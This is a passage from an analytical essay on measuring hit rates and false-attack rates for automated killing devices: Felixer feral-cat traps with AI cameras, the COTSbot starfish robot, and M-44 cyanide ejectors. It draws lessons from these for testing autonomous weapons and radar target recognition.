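The trial's headline figure of 99.93% accuracy on non-targets has the same weakness as a pooled rate in Tasmania. Its 17,425 events included 2,389 vehicle passes, 3,527 events with no obvious animal, such as blowing debris, and more than 5,500 passes by small rodents. The false-attack rate for red kangaroos was eight in 1,191, or 0.7%, about ten times the overall rate, and for bilbies it was one in 164.

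Pedler and colleagues also recorded 11 upgrades to the device's software during the study. The upgrades let the manufacturer fix faults as they appeared, but they make the results harder to apply elsewhere. Someone who buys a Felixer today will not get the version that spared 1,024 non-targets in 2018, so they can't assume it will have the same hit rate or error rate.

### The AI camera and local retraining

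The makers responded to the misfirings by adding a camera with image-recognition software. The software works alongside the lasers and estimates ten times a second whether the passing animal is a target. In principle this addresses the weakness with devils, because a picture shows colour, markings and head shape.

The manufacturer told Robley and colleagues that the upgrade raised the hit rate from about 45% to 75% and cut false attacks from about 12% to 4%. The Australian Wildlife Conservancy, which helped develop the camera on Kangaroo Island, describes the rate of non-target detections as almost zero but gives no figures. There is less published evidence. In the Strzelecki Desert, the AI model's hit rate was 44%, far below the manufacturer's 75% and hardly better than that of the lasers alone on their standard setting.

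The AI model did not fire at any non-target there in 601 nights. The two older models had made 11 errors in 4,723 nights, a rate that would produce about 1.4 errors in 601 nights. If the camera made no difference and errors occur independently, the chance of seeing none would be about one in four. The result is encouraging but could easily be luck, and the desert has no devils or koalas to test the camera on.

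Image-recognition software can also be less accurate in new places because it learns from examples. Brook (2025) notes that commercial software for identifying wildlife in photographs is usually less reliable locally because it hasn't been trained on enough pictures from the area. Reardon-Smith says Felixer operators have to train the AI in each new setting, and generally leave the device in photo-only mode for several months until it stops misidentifying other animals. One national parks employee complained that "everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm".

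Waiting for the mistakes to stop is a reasonable way to train the software, but it doesn't measure the error rate well. Suppose a device wrongly attacks 1% of non-targets, 100 of them pass every fortnight, and retraining has no effect. Each fortnight has about a 37% chance of passing without an error, so the chance of at least one error-free fortnight in four is about 84%. The operator would arm the device after the first one. A fair test would freeze the software after training and then count its errors over a new period of a length fixed in advance.

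Results for the hardest cases are still missing. Felixers remain barred from mainland Tasmania. Cradle Coast Authority's *Improving Felixer cat control technology for use in Tasmanian Devil habitat* describes a 2024–2026 project to train the AI to recognise devils at Woolnorth and on Maria Island, but it gives no error rates. In Western Australia, the state conservation department ran the AI version in the southern forests for just over a year across 2025 and 2026. Page's *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats* reports that cat activity fell and that scientists are still analysing the data. The fall suggests that the device hit some of its targets. It doesn't show how many other animals the device would have attacked, or whether the camera works better than the lasers in a forest.

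### Recognising vehicles under changed conditions

Military engineers have long known that a recognition system can do well on familiar images and badly on slightly different ones. In the 1990s the US research agency DARPA and the Air Force ran a programme called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) to develop software that identifies vehicles in radar images. They released a public set of images, which researchers still use, showing ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer, the machine that worries Wood in the case of anti-tank weapons.

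Researchers test their software on these images in two ways. Under "standard operating conditions", they usually train it on pictures taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test it on pictures taken at 15 degrees, so the two sets differ little. Under "extended operating conditions", the test pictures differ more from the training pictures. They may show a steeper viewing angle, a different version of the same tank, or a turret pointing another way. Good modern software identifies about 99% of the vehicles in the standard test. Its accuracy usually drops somewhat when the angle increases to 30 degrees and much further at 45.

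The standard score can also mislead because the MSTAR team took its training and test images of each type of vehicle against much the same patch of ground. Later researchers removed the vehicles from the images and found that software could still identify the missing vehicle from the surrounding ground far more often than by chance. A program that relied on the background would do well in the standard test but lose its advantage when the vehicles moved to another field. Felixer operators would face the same risk if they trained and tested the AI camera at a single site, where most pictures of cats might share one background.

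The usual ten-way test also differs from a Felixer trial because every image shows one of ten known vehicles, and the software only has to choose the right name. The score is not a false-attack rate, because it does not measure what the software would do with a vehicle that is not on the list, such as a combine harvester or a school bus. Some MSTAR experiments do include unfamiliar vehicles to see whether the software rejects them, and these are closer to what Rickards and colleagues did with devils.

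In 2025 a team from China's National University of Defense Technology released ATRNet-STAR, a collection of radar images about ten times as large as MSTAR, with 40 types of vehicle. It includes separate extended tests for changes in the scene, the viewing angle, the direction the vehicle faces, and the radar's frequency and polarisation. Testing one change at a time lets researchers see which one lowers accuracy. The Felixer trials couldn't show this because place, species, software and settings all changed together. But a weapon sent to a new front is likely to meet several of these changes at once, and a system that copes with each separately may still fail when they coincide.

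## Trials before arming: photo-only weeks, a 0.5% limit and human-confirmed kills

Operators must test a Felixer at each new site before they arm it. The Australian Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines Authority (APVMA, 2023) registered the device's poison cartridge in February 2023 and set conditions on its use. According to the guide *Feral cat management tool*, land managers must run the device in photo-only mode for at least two weeks before loading any cartridges. If it misidentifies more than 0.5% of non-targets in that time, they must not arm it.

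Some states add their own conditions. As of July 2023, operators in Western Australia had to run the device in photo-only mode for four weeks and send the results to a government risk assessor before they could buy the poison, according to the Western Australian Feral Cat Working Group's *Felixer grooming traps*. Someone other than the operator therefore decided whether the device was ready. NSW EPA's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge) Order 2022* requires a risk assessment and 72 hours' notice to neighbours, but sets no photo-only period or error limit beyond the national ones. In Victoria, public land managers need a permit and may use the device only on specified Crown land, according to Dempster's *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria*.

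### What the 0.5% is a percentage of

Wayne, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23*, describe three years of tests in the jarrah forests of south-western Australia. They quote the regulator's formula for the rate: "total false firings on all non-targets / total non-target images x 100". The limit therefore applies to the false-attack rate, f, calculated per photograph with all non-target species pooled.

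Pooling all non-target species into one rate can hide a high error rate for a single species, such as the Tasmanian devils in the last section. Suppose devils made up 2% of the non-target passes at some site, and the device fired on 23.1% of them, as it would have in Tasmania, but on no other non-target animals. The pooled rate would be 0.46%, which is under the 0.5% limit, so the operator could load the poison. Counting photographs rather than individual animals also lets a few birds that linger near the device, like the wagtails at Arid Recovery, lower the rate.

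The regulator exempts some species that tolerate 1080 well, and in the jarrah forest these exemptions brought the device under the 0.5% limit. In photo-only mode on the standard setting, it would have fired on 21 of 2,088 non-targets, or 1.01%. But 14 of the 21 were woylies, a small and critically endangered marsupial, and three were western grey kangaroos, and both species are exempt. Counting only the remaining three tammar wallabies and one western brush wallaby, the rate was 0.19%.

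Wayne and colleagues excluded the exempt animals from the numerator but kept their 1,083 passes in the denominator. Removing them from both gives 0.40%, only just within the 0.5% limit. The exemption is reasonable if the aim is to prevent deaths, since a woylie would need to swallow about 19 cartridges to reach the median lethal dose. However, 1.01% is the right measure of how well the device recognises animals.

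### How often a bad device would pass

A short trial with no errors is weak evidence that the true error rate is below 0.5%. By the zero-error formula used for Arid Recovery, showing this with 95% confidence takes 598 independent passes without a mistake, or about 950 if there is one mistake. The rule is easier to satisfy because it compares the observed percentage with the limit and makes no allowance for chance. The table shows how often devices with different true error rates would pass.

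| Non-target passes | Most errors allowed | True rate 0.25% | True rate 1% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 78% | 37% | 13% |
| 200 | 1 | 91% | 40% | 9% |
| 600 | 3 | 93% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 96% | 7% | under 0.1% |

In a trial of 100 passes, one error is a rate of 1%, so a device has to make no errors to meet the 0.5% limit. A device with a true error rate of 1% would still meet the limit more than a third of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.25% would fail more than a fifth of the time.

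The number of passes a device records in two weeks depends on how busy the site is. At Central Perup, one of the jarrah forest sites, Wayne and colleagues' devices recorded 1,955 non-target passes in 533 device-nights of photo-only operation, or about 3.7 a night. At that rate, one device would record about 51 passes in two weeks, and a device with a true error rate of 1% would have a 60% chance of making no errors in that time. Reaching 598 passes would take one device more than five months, or eight devices about three weeks.

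The fortnight is much better at catching gross failures. If a device fires on 23% of devils, 20 independent passes by devils have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one error. The rule works as a check that nothing is badly wrong at a new site, as long as the vulnerable species turn up. It would measure error rates better if the regulator required a minimum number of passes for each species at risk instead of a number of weeks.

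### Numbats in pens, then the forest

Wayne and colleagues ran trials for well over two weeks. They began with the numbat, an endangered termite-eater that nobody had tested with a Felixer. They wanted at least 100 passes and expected that to take a long time in the wild, so they put unarmed devices in pens at Perth Zoo. They recorded 793 passes in a week, with no errors.

That would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.4% if the passes were independent. But they came from only four males, too few to rule out that half of all numbats would trigger the device every time. The field trials added 75 passes by wild numbats, also without an error. A pen is still a sensible place to start with a rare species, since a serious fault would probably show up there within days and no animal would be harmed.

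The team then ran the devices unarmed at field sites and in a fenced sanctuary full of woylies and tammars. After that, they armed up to eight at a time in four areas of about 14,000 hectares each. The devices were an older model with lasers and no AI. Their conservative setting applies extra checks on an animal's height, speed and leg movements, which the standard setting omits.

| Setting | Mode | Hit rate for cats | False-attack rate |
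|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Photo-only | 52% (13 of 25) | 0.05% (1 of 2,186) |
| Conservative | Armed | 31% (25 of 80) | 0% (0 of 2,110) |
| Standard | Photo-only | 69% (11 of 16) | 1.01% (21 of 2,088) |
| Standard | Armed | 42% (5 of 12) | 0.43% (7 of 1,645) |

Across both modes, the conservative setting made one mistake in 4,296 non-target detections, nearly a fifth of which were of the zoo numbats. The standard setting made 28 in 3,733, a rate about 32 times as high. The armed hit rate was about a third higher on the standard setting, but that comparison is based on only 12 cat passes. The 95% range for the hit rate in those passes is about 19% to 68%, so the true gain could be much larger or zero.

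### Choosing between missed targets and wrong attacks

Whether the extra hits are worth the extra mistakes depends on how common cats are relative to non-targets. The jarrah forest devices detected about 167 cats for every 10,000 non-targets. At the armed rates, switching from the conservative to the standard setting would hit about 17 more of those cats and wrongly spray about 43 more of those non-targets. If cats were ten times as common, the switch would hit about 174 more cats, with the same 43 additional mistakes.

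An operator can write this as a rule. Let Δh be the gain in the hit rate, Δf the increase in the false-attack rate, M the harm done by missing a target and W the harm done by a wrong attack. The looser setting is worth using if

p × Δh × M > (1 − p) × Δf × W

W is small for a woylie that gets gel on its tail and hops away, so Wayne and colleagues reasonably recommend the standard setting in most of the forest and the conservative one near the thickets where tammars live. If the bystander were less tolerant, the same device with the same error rates could justify using the conservative setting in most of the forest too.

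A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-attack rate, with one point for each possible setting. The 69% hit rate and the zero error rate in the table come from different settings, so a seller who quoted them together would be describing performance that no single setting achieves. Weapon buyers should also ask which setting soldiers will use and who may change it.

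### Why the hit rate fell when the poison went in

The hit rate dropped from 52% in photo-only mode to 31% when the device was armed on one setting, and from 69% to 42% on the other. Arming the device should not change what its sensors detect, because the same program makes the decision in both modes. Hall (2023) reports a similar drop in Bush Heritage Australia's trial, from 45% of 33 cat detections in photo-only mode to 31% of 52 when armed. None of the three drops is large enough on its own to rule out chance, but the hit rate was lower in armed mode each time.

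Wayne and colleagues are uncertain of the cause, but they think the most likely explanation is that the same cats keep passing an unarmed device. A resident cat that walks past side-on every few nights can be counted as a hit each time. Once the device is armed, it sprays and kills that cat on an early pass, while a cat that rushes past or stops to stare survives and is missed again.

Arming the device can lower its hit rate without any change in the sensors, but only if some cats are easier to recognise than others. Suppose the device recognises half of the cats on 90% of their passes and the other half on 20%. If every cat walks past ten times in photo-only mode, the overall hit rate is 55%. When the device is armed, an easy cat makes about 1.1 passes on average by the time it is sprayed. A difficult cat makes about 4.5, if it stops coming after ten. The hit rate over all these passes is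 34%.

The data show some sign of this. In the photo-only run at Central Perup, one location produced six of the 11 hits, probably from very few cats. Differences between sites cannot fully explain the drop, because the hit rate also fell within North Perup (from 13 of 25 to 4 of 12) and within Central Perup.

Testers can reduce the problem by including the hit rate for each animal's first pass. In the example it would be 55% in both modes, because no cat has died yet. They could also report the share of individual animals that the device eventually attacks. At Central Perup the armed devices fired on only 42% of cat passes but on all five of the cats they detected, and at least four of the five probably died. The gel hit the fifth cat in the face, and that cat later appeared on camera.

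The same selection can make a device look safer over time. If it kills or frightens away the bystanders it most easily mistakes for targets, it will make fewer errors with those that remain. The error rate for woylies fell from 1.4% to 0.6% when Wayne and colleagues armed the devices on the standard setting. Few if any woylies would have died, but some may have learned to avoid the box. The unarmed rate is therefore the better estimate for a population that has never encountered the device.

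The team also moved one device before arming it, because so many woylies were using the spot. This was a good use of the photo-only results, but it meant that the unarmed error rate was measured on a slightly different deployment from the armed one. A tester who moves devices in response to a trial should ideally run a short second trial in the new positions.

Test equipment can also change animals' behaviour. At North Perup, Wayne and colleagues placed monitoring cameras within five metres of the Felixers. Nine of the 20 cats that the devices missed had moved too slowly to count as targets, and the team suspects that the cameras distracted them. At later sites, the team placed the cameras further away and hid the devices better, and only two more cats were missed for moving too slowly.

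An unarmed run also leaves the firing mechanism untested. It could not have shown that the gel would hit all four wrongly sprayed woylies only on the tail, or how often an armed device would be out of action. In the armed stage at North Perup, the team lost 30% of device-nights to faults, flat batteries and human error.

### Tags for the cats that should live

Pet cats and feral cats have the same body, so no improvement to the lasers or the camera will reliably tell them apart. The Felixer's makers instead use a Bluetooth tag on the pet's collar, and the device does not fire when it receives the tag's signal. The Peel-Harvey Catchment Council (PHCC, 2023) included these tags in a photo-only trial of six devices on farms and reserves around Dryandra in Western Australia, and described the trial as the tags' first field test.

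A tag protects only the animals that wear one. Suppose that owners tag 90% of the pets in a district and that each tag works on 95% of passes. About 14.5% of pet passes would then be unprotected, and at the armed hit rate of 42% the device would spray pets on about 6% of pet passes, far above the 0.5% limit. A trial of the tags should therefore count untagged pets and flat batteries as well as the passes on which a working tag stopped the device. In New South Wales, which does not rely on tags, the NSW EPA requires operators to warn neighbours that pets and working dogs could be poisoned, and to advise keeping them out of the area.

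The device treats any cat without a tag signal as feral, so a pet's safety depends on its owner hearing about the programme and acting in time. In a war, many people at risk would never receive a tag, and enemy fighters would have a strong reason to steal or copy one.

### Starfish robots with a person in the loop

In early reef trials of COTSbot, the starfish-killing robot, Matt Dunbabin's team required a person to confirm each identification before the robot could inject. When the software's confidence in an identification was low, the robot took a photograph and moved on. Someone checked the picture later, and the team used the result to improve the software. The team planned to let the robot inject on its own once it had proved reliable.

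This arrangement tests more of the machine than a photo-only run does, because the robot actually approaches the starfish and injects it. If the reviewer rejects two of 400 proposed injections, the robot acting alone would have had a wrong-target share of 0.5%. Like a list of carcasses, the reviewer's log isn't enough to calculate the false-attack rate. Calculating the hit rate would also require divers to search the same stretch of reef afterwards and count the starfish that the robot passed over.

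The result also depends on how carefully the reviewer looks. A reviewer who has approved 300 correct proposals in a row may approve the next one almost automatically. Testers can measure this by slipping in proposals they know are wrong, such as ones showing a harmless starfish, and counting how many the reviewer catches.

Publicity for COTSbot and its smaller successor, RangerBot, has claimed 99.4 per cent accuracy in detecting starfish. The best-known technical account of the early software is *Robotic Detection and Tracking of Crown-of-Thorns Starfish* (2015), by Feras Dayoub, Dunbabin and Peter Corke. They trained the software on underwater footage and tested it in a laboratory, where a robotic arm moved a camera at various speeds and heights over life-size pictures of starfish on a reef. This was a reasonable test of tracking from a moving camera, but it can't show how often a robot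 would inject the wrong animal on a living reef, in murky water, with starfish half hidden under coral.

The percentage would be hard to interpret even if it had been measured on a reef. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, or ph + (1 − p)(1 − f). If one object in 100 is a crown-of-thorns starfish, software that never reports one is 99% accurate. At the same base rate, software that is right 99.4% of the time about both starfish and other objects would have a wrong-target share of 37%.

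Accuracy is also harder to interpret when a robot can abstain. If a robot meets 1,000 objects, leaves 200 for a person to judge, and classifies 795 of the other 800 correctly, it is right in 99.4% of its decisions but only 79.5% of its encounters. Leaving doubtful cases alone is a very good policy for a robot hunting starfish, because a starfish it skips will still be on the reef next week. But a robot can reach almost any accuracy by skipping enough cases, so the developers need to publish the number skipped along with the accuracy.

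### Running a weapon with the weapon disabled

The nearest military equivalent of photo-only mode is a run in which the sensors and recognition software work normally but the weapon cannot fire. Missile engineers already run similar "captive carry" tests, in which an aircraft carries a missile with a working seeker but does not release it. Testers could do the same with an air-defence battery beside a civilian flight path, a ship's gun in a busy strait, or a loitering munition flying over farmland without its warhead. The software would log what it would have attacked, and the testers would compare the log with air traffic records, ship transponder data or reports from observers on the ground.

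Trials with the weapon disarmed are easiest in peacetime and on friendly territory, where there are plenty of bystanders and no enemies. They can measure the false-attack rate on ordinary traffic quite well, but not the hit rate. To measure that, testers would have to drive real or captured military vehicles through the same area with the system at the same settings. Testers also can't run a trial in a town the enemy holds, and civilians who are fleeing or sheltering may look and move differently than they did in peacetime. An army could still leave a newly arrived system disarmed at the front for its first weeks, as Felixer operators do at a new site, if commanders were willing to wait.

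The Western Australian practice of sending the results to an outside assessor before anyone can buy the poison would transfer well to weapons trials. So would a stage of human confirmation after the disarmed run, as long as the testers recorded every rejected proposal. The exemptions would not transfer, because they rely on the tolerance that animals such as the woylie have for 1080, and civilians have no comparable tolerance for missiles.

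The 0.5% limit should not be applied to autonomous weapons either. At 3.7 non-target passes a night, a Felixer at the limit would make about one mistake every eight weeks. A weapon with the same false-attack rate, watching a road that carries 10,000 civilian vehicles a day, would attack 50 of them daily.

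## Cyanide ejectors in the United States: what kill records show and what they miss

Since 1970, except for a break of a few years, American government trappers have killed coyotes with the M-44, a much simpler device than the Felixer. It is a baited, spring-loaded tube that shoots cyanide into the mouth of an animal that tugs on it. It has no camera, laser or software, and it does not record animals that walk past or sniff the bait and leave. The trappers' main evidence about mistakes is therefore their record of dead animals.

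### How a device without sensors selects its victims

USDA Wildlife Services' *The Use of Sodium Cyanide in Wildlife Damage Management* (2019), a risk assessment by the federal agency that controls predators for farmers, describes how the device works. The trapper sinks a tube into the ground and wraps the part that sticks out in wool, fur or gauze soaked in scent. From above, the device is about the size of a quarter. When an animal bites the top and pulls up, a spring drives a plunger through a capsule of 0.88 grams of sodium cyanide powder. Moisture in the mouth turns the powder into hydrogen cyanide, which kills within one to five minutes, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *Discontinuing the use of M-44 Devices that Deliver Sodium Cyanide* (2024).

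Like a landmine, an M-44 waits for its victim to set it off, with nobody there to call off the attack. For an animal that visits the site,

chance of death = chance that it bites × chance that it then pulls hard enough × chance that it gets a lethal dose

Trappers can influence the first two factors. They choose scents that attract members of the dog family, and they set how hard an animal must pull to trigger the device. Young (2016), in *Modifying M-44s to reduce risk of activation by swift fox*, tested devices set at different heights, hoping to spare the swift fox, a small species that some states list as threatened, while still killing coyotes.

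Trappers also choose where to put the device, which affects who or what comes near it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) forbids them to place one within 50 feet of a public road or path or within 200 feet of a lake or stream. They must also keep M-44s out of prairie dog towns, a rule that protects the endangered black-footed ferret. But the device can't identify what is pulling it, so a raccoon that likes the smell and pulls hard enough will set it off just as a coyote would.

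### Fifty years of carcasses

Connolly (1988), in *M-44 sodium cyanide ejectors in the animal damage control program, 1976-1986*, added up the federal programme's records from 14 western states. In just over 11 years, M-44s killed 103,255 animals. Of these, 92,843 were coyotes, 5,544 were foxes or wild dogs that also counted as targets, and 4,868 (4.7%) were non-targets. Most of the non-targets were skunks, opossums and raccoons, but they also included 14 black bears, a mountain lion and a calf.

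The share of kills that were non-target animals varied widely between states. In Montana, 17 of 4,172 animals killed were non-targets (0.4%). In Oklahoma the figure was 636 of 3,995 (16%), mostly skunks and opossums. Trappers in both states used the same kind of device under the same label. Oklahoma may have had more skunks and opossums for every coyote, or its trappers may have chosen worse places to set the devices, but we can't tell which from kill records alone.

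Oklahoma's later record is just as hard to interpret. By 2011–2015 its wrong-target share was only 1.3%, according to USDA Wildlife Services figures. The share fell mostly because the devices killed more coyotes. Target kills rose from about 300 a year to 3,170, while non-target kills fell only from about 57 a year to 41. Trappers were probably setting many more devices by then, in which case non-target kills per device also fell, but the share doesn't measure that rate.

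The programme killed 53,730 animals with M-44s nationwide from 2003 to 2006, according to *M-44 (Sodium Cyanide) Mortalities*, a table of federal data compiled by PEER, a group that supports public employees on environmental issues. From 2011 to 2015 it killed an average of 14,321 animals a year, of which 362 (2.5%) were non-targets. The total fell to about 6,000 in 2022, according to the Center for a Humane Economy, which campaigns against the device. It was 4,664 in 2024 and 202 in 2025, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *"Cyanide Bombs" Killed Dramatically Less Wildlife in 2025, Data Shows* (2026).

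The 96% fall in one year is almost no evidence of how accurate the device is. Wildlife Services killed 61,266 coyotes in 2025 by all methods, so they had not become scarce. The most likely explanation is that its trappers set far fewer M-44s. The Center gives no reason for the drop, and its figure of more than 2,458 unintended deaths in 2025 covers traps, snares and guns as well as cyanide.

### Cameras supply the missing denominator

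Shivik, Mastro and Young (2014, *Animal attendance at M-44 sodium cyanide ejector sites for coyotes*) used motion-activated cameras to count the animals that visited M-44s without setting them off. They first checked whether the cameras deterred coyotes, and found that coyotes triggered the devices about as often with a camera as without one.

Over 832 site-days, coyotes visited 29 times and 18 other species visited 1,597 times, which is 55 other visits for every coyote visit, or a base rate of 1.8%. But Shivik and colleagues also report a mean ratio of only 2.8 to one across 22 sites, which would correspond to a base rate of about 26%. The two figures can differ this much if a few sites received most of the other visits, because quiet and busy sites count equally in the mean. Sites with no coyote visits have no defined ratio, and leaving them out would lower the mean further. The raw counts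 are the better guide to how many bystanders the devices encounter in total.

The other species were much less likely than coyotes to touch the device with their noses or mouths, and no animal outside the dog family set one off. With about 1,600 independent visits, the zero-error formula would put the upper limit on that false-attack rate at about 0.2%, but the visits may not have been independent, because the same cow or raccoon may have returned every day. The true rate can't be zero, because the kill records list more than a hundred raccoons a year.

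Combining the cameras with the carcasses gives a rough measure of how selective the device is. Rearranging the formula for the ratio of wrong attacks to correct ones gives

f / h = (other animals killed / coyotes killed) × (coyote visits / other visits)

In 2011–2015, M-44s killed an average of 13,285 coyotes and 1,036 other animals a year, with foxes and dogs counted among the others to match the camera study's categories. A coyote's visit was about 700 times as likely as another animal's to end in a recorded death if calculated from the raw visit counts, but only about 36 times as likely if calculated from the mean ratio. Both estimates apply visits at a small number of sites to kills in 17 states, so even this wide range may be wrong. But the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the count of visits, which the agency does not routinely collect.

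### How a successful programme worsens its own record

The effect of the base rate is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a device kills the animal on 20% of visits by coyotes and 1% of visits by other animals. The table shows what happens when only the number of visits changes.

| Coyote visits | Other visits | Coyotes killed | Others killed | Wrong-target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
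| 100 | 100 | 20 | 1 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 10 | 83% |
| 10 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 33% |

If coyotes and other animals visit equally often, the device looks very selective, killing 20 coyotes for every bystander. At a site with 10 coyote visits and 1,000 visits by other animals, the same device kills five bystanders for every coyote. Air-defence crews can face a similar imbalance, as Patriot missile crews did in Iraq in 2003, when friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles.

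The ratio in the second row is high, but less than twice the ratio in the raw camera counts, which was 55 other visits per coyote. At the camera ratio, the invented device would have a wrong-target share of 73%. The recorded share for real M-44s is far lower, so they must discriminate much better than the invented device.

The last row shows the first site after trappers have killed or driven off most of the coyotes. Even if the trappers had halved the device's false-attack rate to 0.5% during that time, the wrong-target share would still have risen from 4.8% to 20%.

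The number of bystanders killed per night of operation would have halved, which makes it a better record of the improvement. USDA Wildlife Services gives such figures for 2011–2015: 9.0 targets and 0.2 non-targets per 1,000 device-nights. (The assessment calls its 1.5 million device-nights a five-year total but divides them into yearly kills. If they really are a five-year total, both rates should be five times as high.)

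Connolly's figures show no sign that the programme as a whole was running out of coyotes. Between 1977 and 1981, M-44s killed 1.1 to 1.4 targets per device-year, with little change over time. A total covering 14 states could still hide a decline on one ranch. On individual ranches, it helps that the EPA requires trappers to remove a device if they find no sign within 30 days that a target predator has visited. A device should therefore not remain for months where only bystanders visit.

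### Who decides what counts as a non-target

The EPA's label lists the permitted targets as coyotes, red foxes, gray foxes, and wild or feral dogs. USDA Wildlife Services' *M-44 Use and Restrictions* (2024), the agency's instructions to its trappers, says that states may shorten this list but not lengthen it. A gray fox can therefore be a target in one state and a non-target in another.

The records for 2011–2015 list some species as both targets and non-targets. On average, M-44s killed 435 gray foxes a year as targets and 76 as non-targets. For dogs, the averages were 29 and 30. The agency identified six of the 30 as actual or possible pets, including neighbours' dogs that had wandered as far as seven miles. The others were feral dogs or uncollared dogs that nobody could identify.

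Connolly's earlier table lists all 948 dogs as "wild dogs" in the target column, and the detailed list of non-targets includes no dogs. Either M-44s killed no pets in 11 years, or trappers recorded the pets as wild. If half of those dogs had counted as non-targets, as in the later records, the wrong-target share would have been 5.2% instead of 4.7%.

Foxes make a bigger difference because there are more of them. The next table recalculates the wrong-target share under two fixed definitions.

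| Period | As recorded | All dogs, red foxes and gray foxes are targets | Only coyotes are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–86 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 10.1% |
| 2003–06 | not separated | 3.9% | 10.6% |
| 2011–15 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 7.2% |

The share fell between the first period and the last under both definitions, so relabelling can't explain all of the improvement. But in 2011–2015, the share was almost five times as high under one definition as under the other.

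A stricter definition of a target would change the wrong-target share much more. The label allows trappers to kill coyotes "suspected of preying on livestock", but *Time to Retire the M-44*, by the American environmental group NRDC, points out that the device kills any coyote that tugs on it, including those that have never bothered livestock. If half the coyotes killed in 2011–2015 had never attacked livestock, and the operator had counted only the attackers as targets, the wrong-target share would have been about 49%. Nobody can calculate the real figure, because it usually isn't obvious whether a dead coyote had attacked livestock.

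The one grizzly bear in Connolly's records shows why "non-target" should be defined before the results are known. The bear died in Montana in 1978, after officials had twice moved it for killing sheep, and they said they would have removed it anyway. Connolly rightly still listed it as a non-target. If operators could reclassify an animal afterwards because they welcomed its death, the wrong-target share would measure their opinion of the animals killed as well as the device's performance.

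### The boy in Idaho and the ban on federal land

In 2017 a boy in Idaho accidentally set off an M-44 on public land 400 feet from his home. The cyanide killed the family dog and injured the boy. The wind blew much of the cyanide away from him, but he still had health problems years later, according to *Huffman Celebrates Bureau of Land Management's Decision*, a statement from the office of Rep. Huffman, who wants to ban the device.

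Such an event appears in a list of kills only as one dead dog. Wildlife Services keeps separate reports of human exposure to cyanide from M-44s, which show 44 cases between fiscal years 1984 and 2019, none fatal. Of these, 26 involved its own employees, mostly while they were setting or inspecting the devices. The other 18 involved members of the public, and ten of those involved tampering. The 2019 assessment states that agency policy requires M-44s to be at least half a mile from any house unless the agency approves an exception. The Idaho device was well within half a mile of a house.

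The Bureau of Land Management cited the Idaho case when it banned M-44s on the more than 245 million acres of federal land it manages, under a November 2023 agreement. Trappers could still use them on private property, according to Cowboy State Daily's *As Trump Moves To Allow 'Cyanide Bombs' To Kill Coyotes* (2026). Less than 1% of the M-44s that Wildlife Services used in 2022 were on the bureau's land, so the ban can explain very little of the later fall in kills.

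In April 2026, the two agencies replaced that agreement with the Bureau of Land Management's *Master Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), which omits the ban. Wildlife Services must notify the local land office before using M-44s, and the office has 72 hours to reply. Humane World Action Fund (2026), which opposes the change, acknowledges that the memorandum does not explicitly authorise the devices. The bureau says it will consider them case by case (Yachnin, 2026, *BLM, USDA agree to renew use of 'cyanide bombs'*).

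Wildlife Services defends the M-44 as highly selective, because members of the dog family made up 98.7% of the animals it was known to have killed in 2011–2015. The agency also argues that training, warning signs and placement rules keep the risk to people low. Connolly adds that the M-44 is practical on Texas ranches, where thick vegetation hides coyotes from aircraft and livestock interfere more with steel traps.

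Critics object to how severe the mistakes are and to the lack of consent from people who use the land. Collette Adkins of the Center for Biological Diversity argues that a device that can kill endangered animals and family pets is too dangerous to use anywhere, and that ranchers could attract fewer predators by disposing of livestock carcasses properly. Wilderness Watch's *Tell BLM*, a petition against the reversal, objects that the government gave no notice and took no public comments.

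Critics usually call the M-44 "indiscriminate", which is hard to reconcile with the camera study, in which hundreds of visits by other animals ended harmlessly. But their main worry is the risk to a child or dog that finds an M-44, and the agency's percentages don't measure that. A wrong-target share of 2.5% compares dead bystanders with dead coyotes. The yearly report required by the new memorandum won't supply the missing figure either, because it covers the species killed and the poisons used, but not visits, device-nights or firings that left no carcass.

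### Firings with no body

In 2011–2015, Wildlife Services recorded an average of 9,757 firings a year in which trappers found no carcass, about 40% of all firings. In some cases an animal had probably knocked the device or pulled it from the side, and escaped the dose. In others the animal died in thick cover, or a scavenger or a person removed the body. The EPA requires trappers to check each device only once a week, which leaves time for a carcass to disappear. Trappers note the suspected cause in their diaries, but Wildlife Services does not enter it in its database.

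Texas accounted for more than two-thirds of these firings. It had 6,709 a year, compared with 5,689 known kills.

To estimate unrecorded deaths, USDA Wildlife Services assumes that half of the unexplained firings killed an animal, with the same mix of species as the carcasses its trappers found. This adds about 4,757 target and 123 non-target animals a year. The non-target share stays at 2.5% because the method assumes the same share among the unrecorded deaths.

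The agency says that the trappers' diaries support the assumption, but the assumption could easily be wrong. A skunk is smaller than a coyote and probably harder to find in long grass, so the dead animals that were never found may include a higher share of non-targets than the carcasses that were. If 10% of the unfound animals were non-targets, the overall share would be 4.4%. If all of them were, which is very unlikely, it would be 27%.

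Each capsule also contains coloured fluorescent particles that cling around the victim's mouth and show up under ultraviolet light. An examiner can use them to confirm that an M-44 killed a particular animal, but only if someone finds the body.

### Following the bystanders instead

Researchers can mark live bystander animals before a poisoning operation and check on them afterwards, rather than rely on finding carcasses by chance. Kemp, Mosen and colleagues (2018), in *Kea survival during aerial poisoning for rat and possum control*, did this in New Zealand with the kea, a large, endangered parrot. Helicopters scatter cereal pellets containing 1080 over forests there to kill rats and possums. Like an M-44, a pellet has no means of identifying the animal that finds it, so whether a kea dies depends largely on whether it chooses to eat the bait.

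Between 2008 and 2016, Kemp and colleagues followed 205 kea through 19 poisoning operations. Some birds went through more than one, making 222 cases. In 209 cases, the bird carried a radio tag that changed its signal when the bird stopped moving. The team usually reached the tag within a day of receiving that signal. They monitored every bird for at least three weeks, by which time rain had washed the poison out of the pellets.

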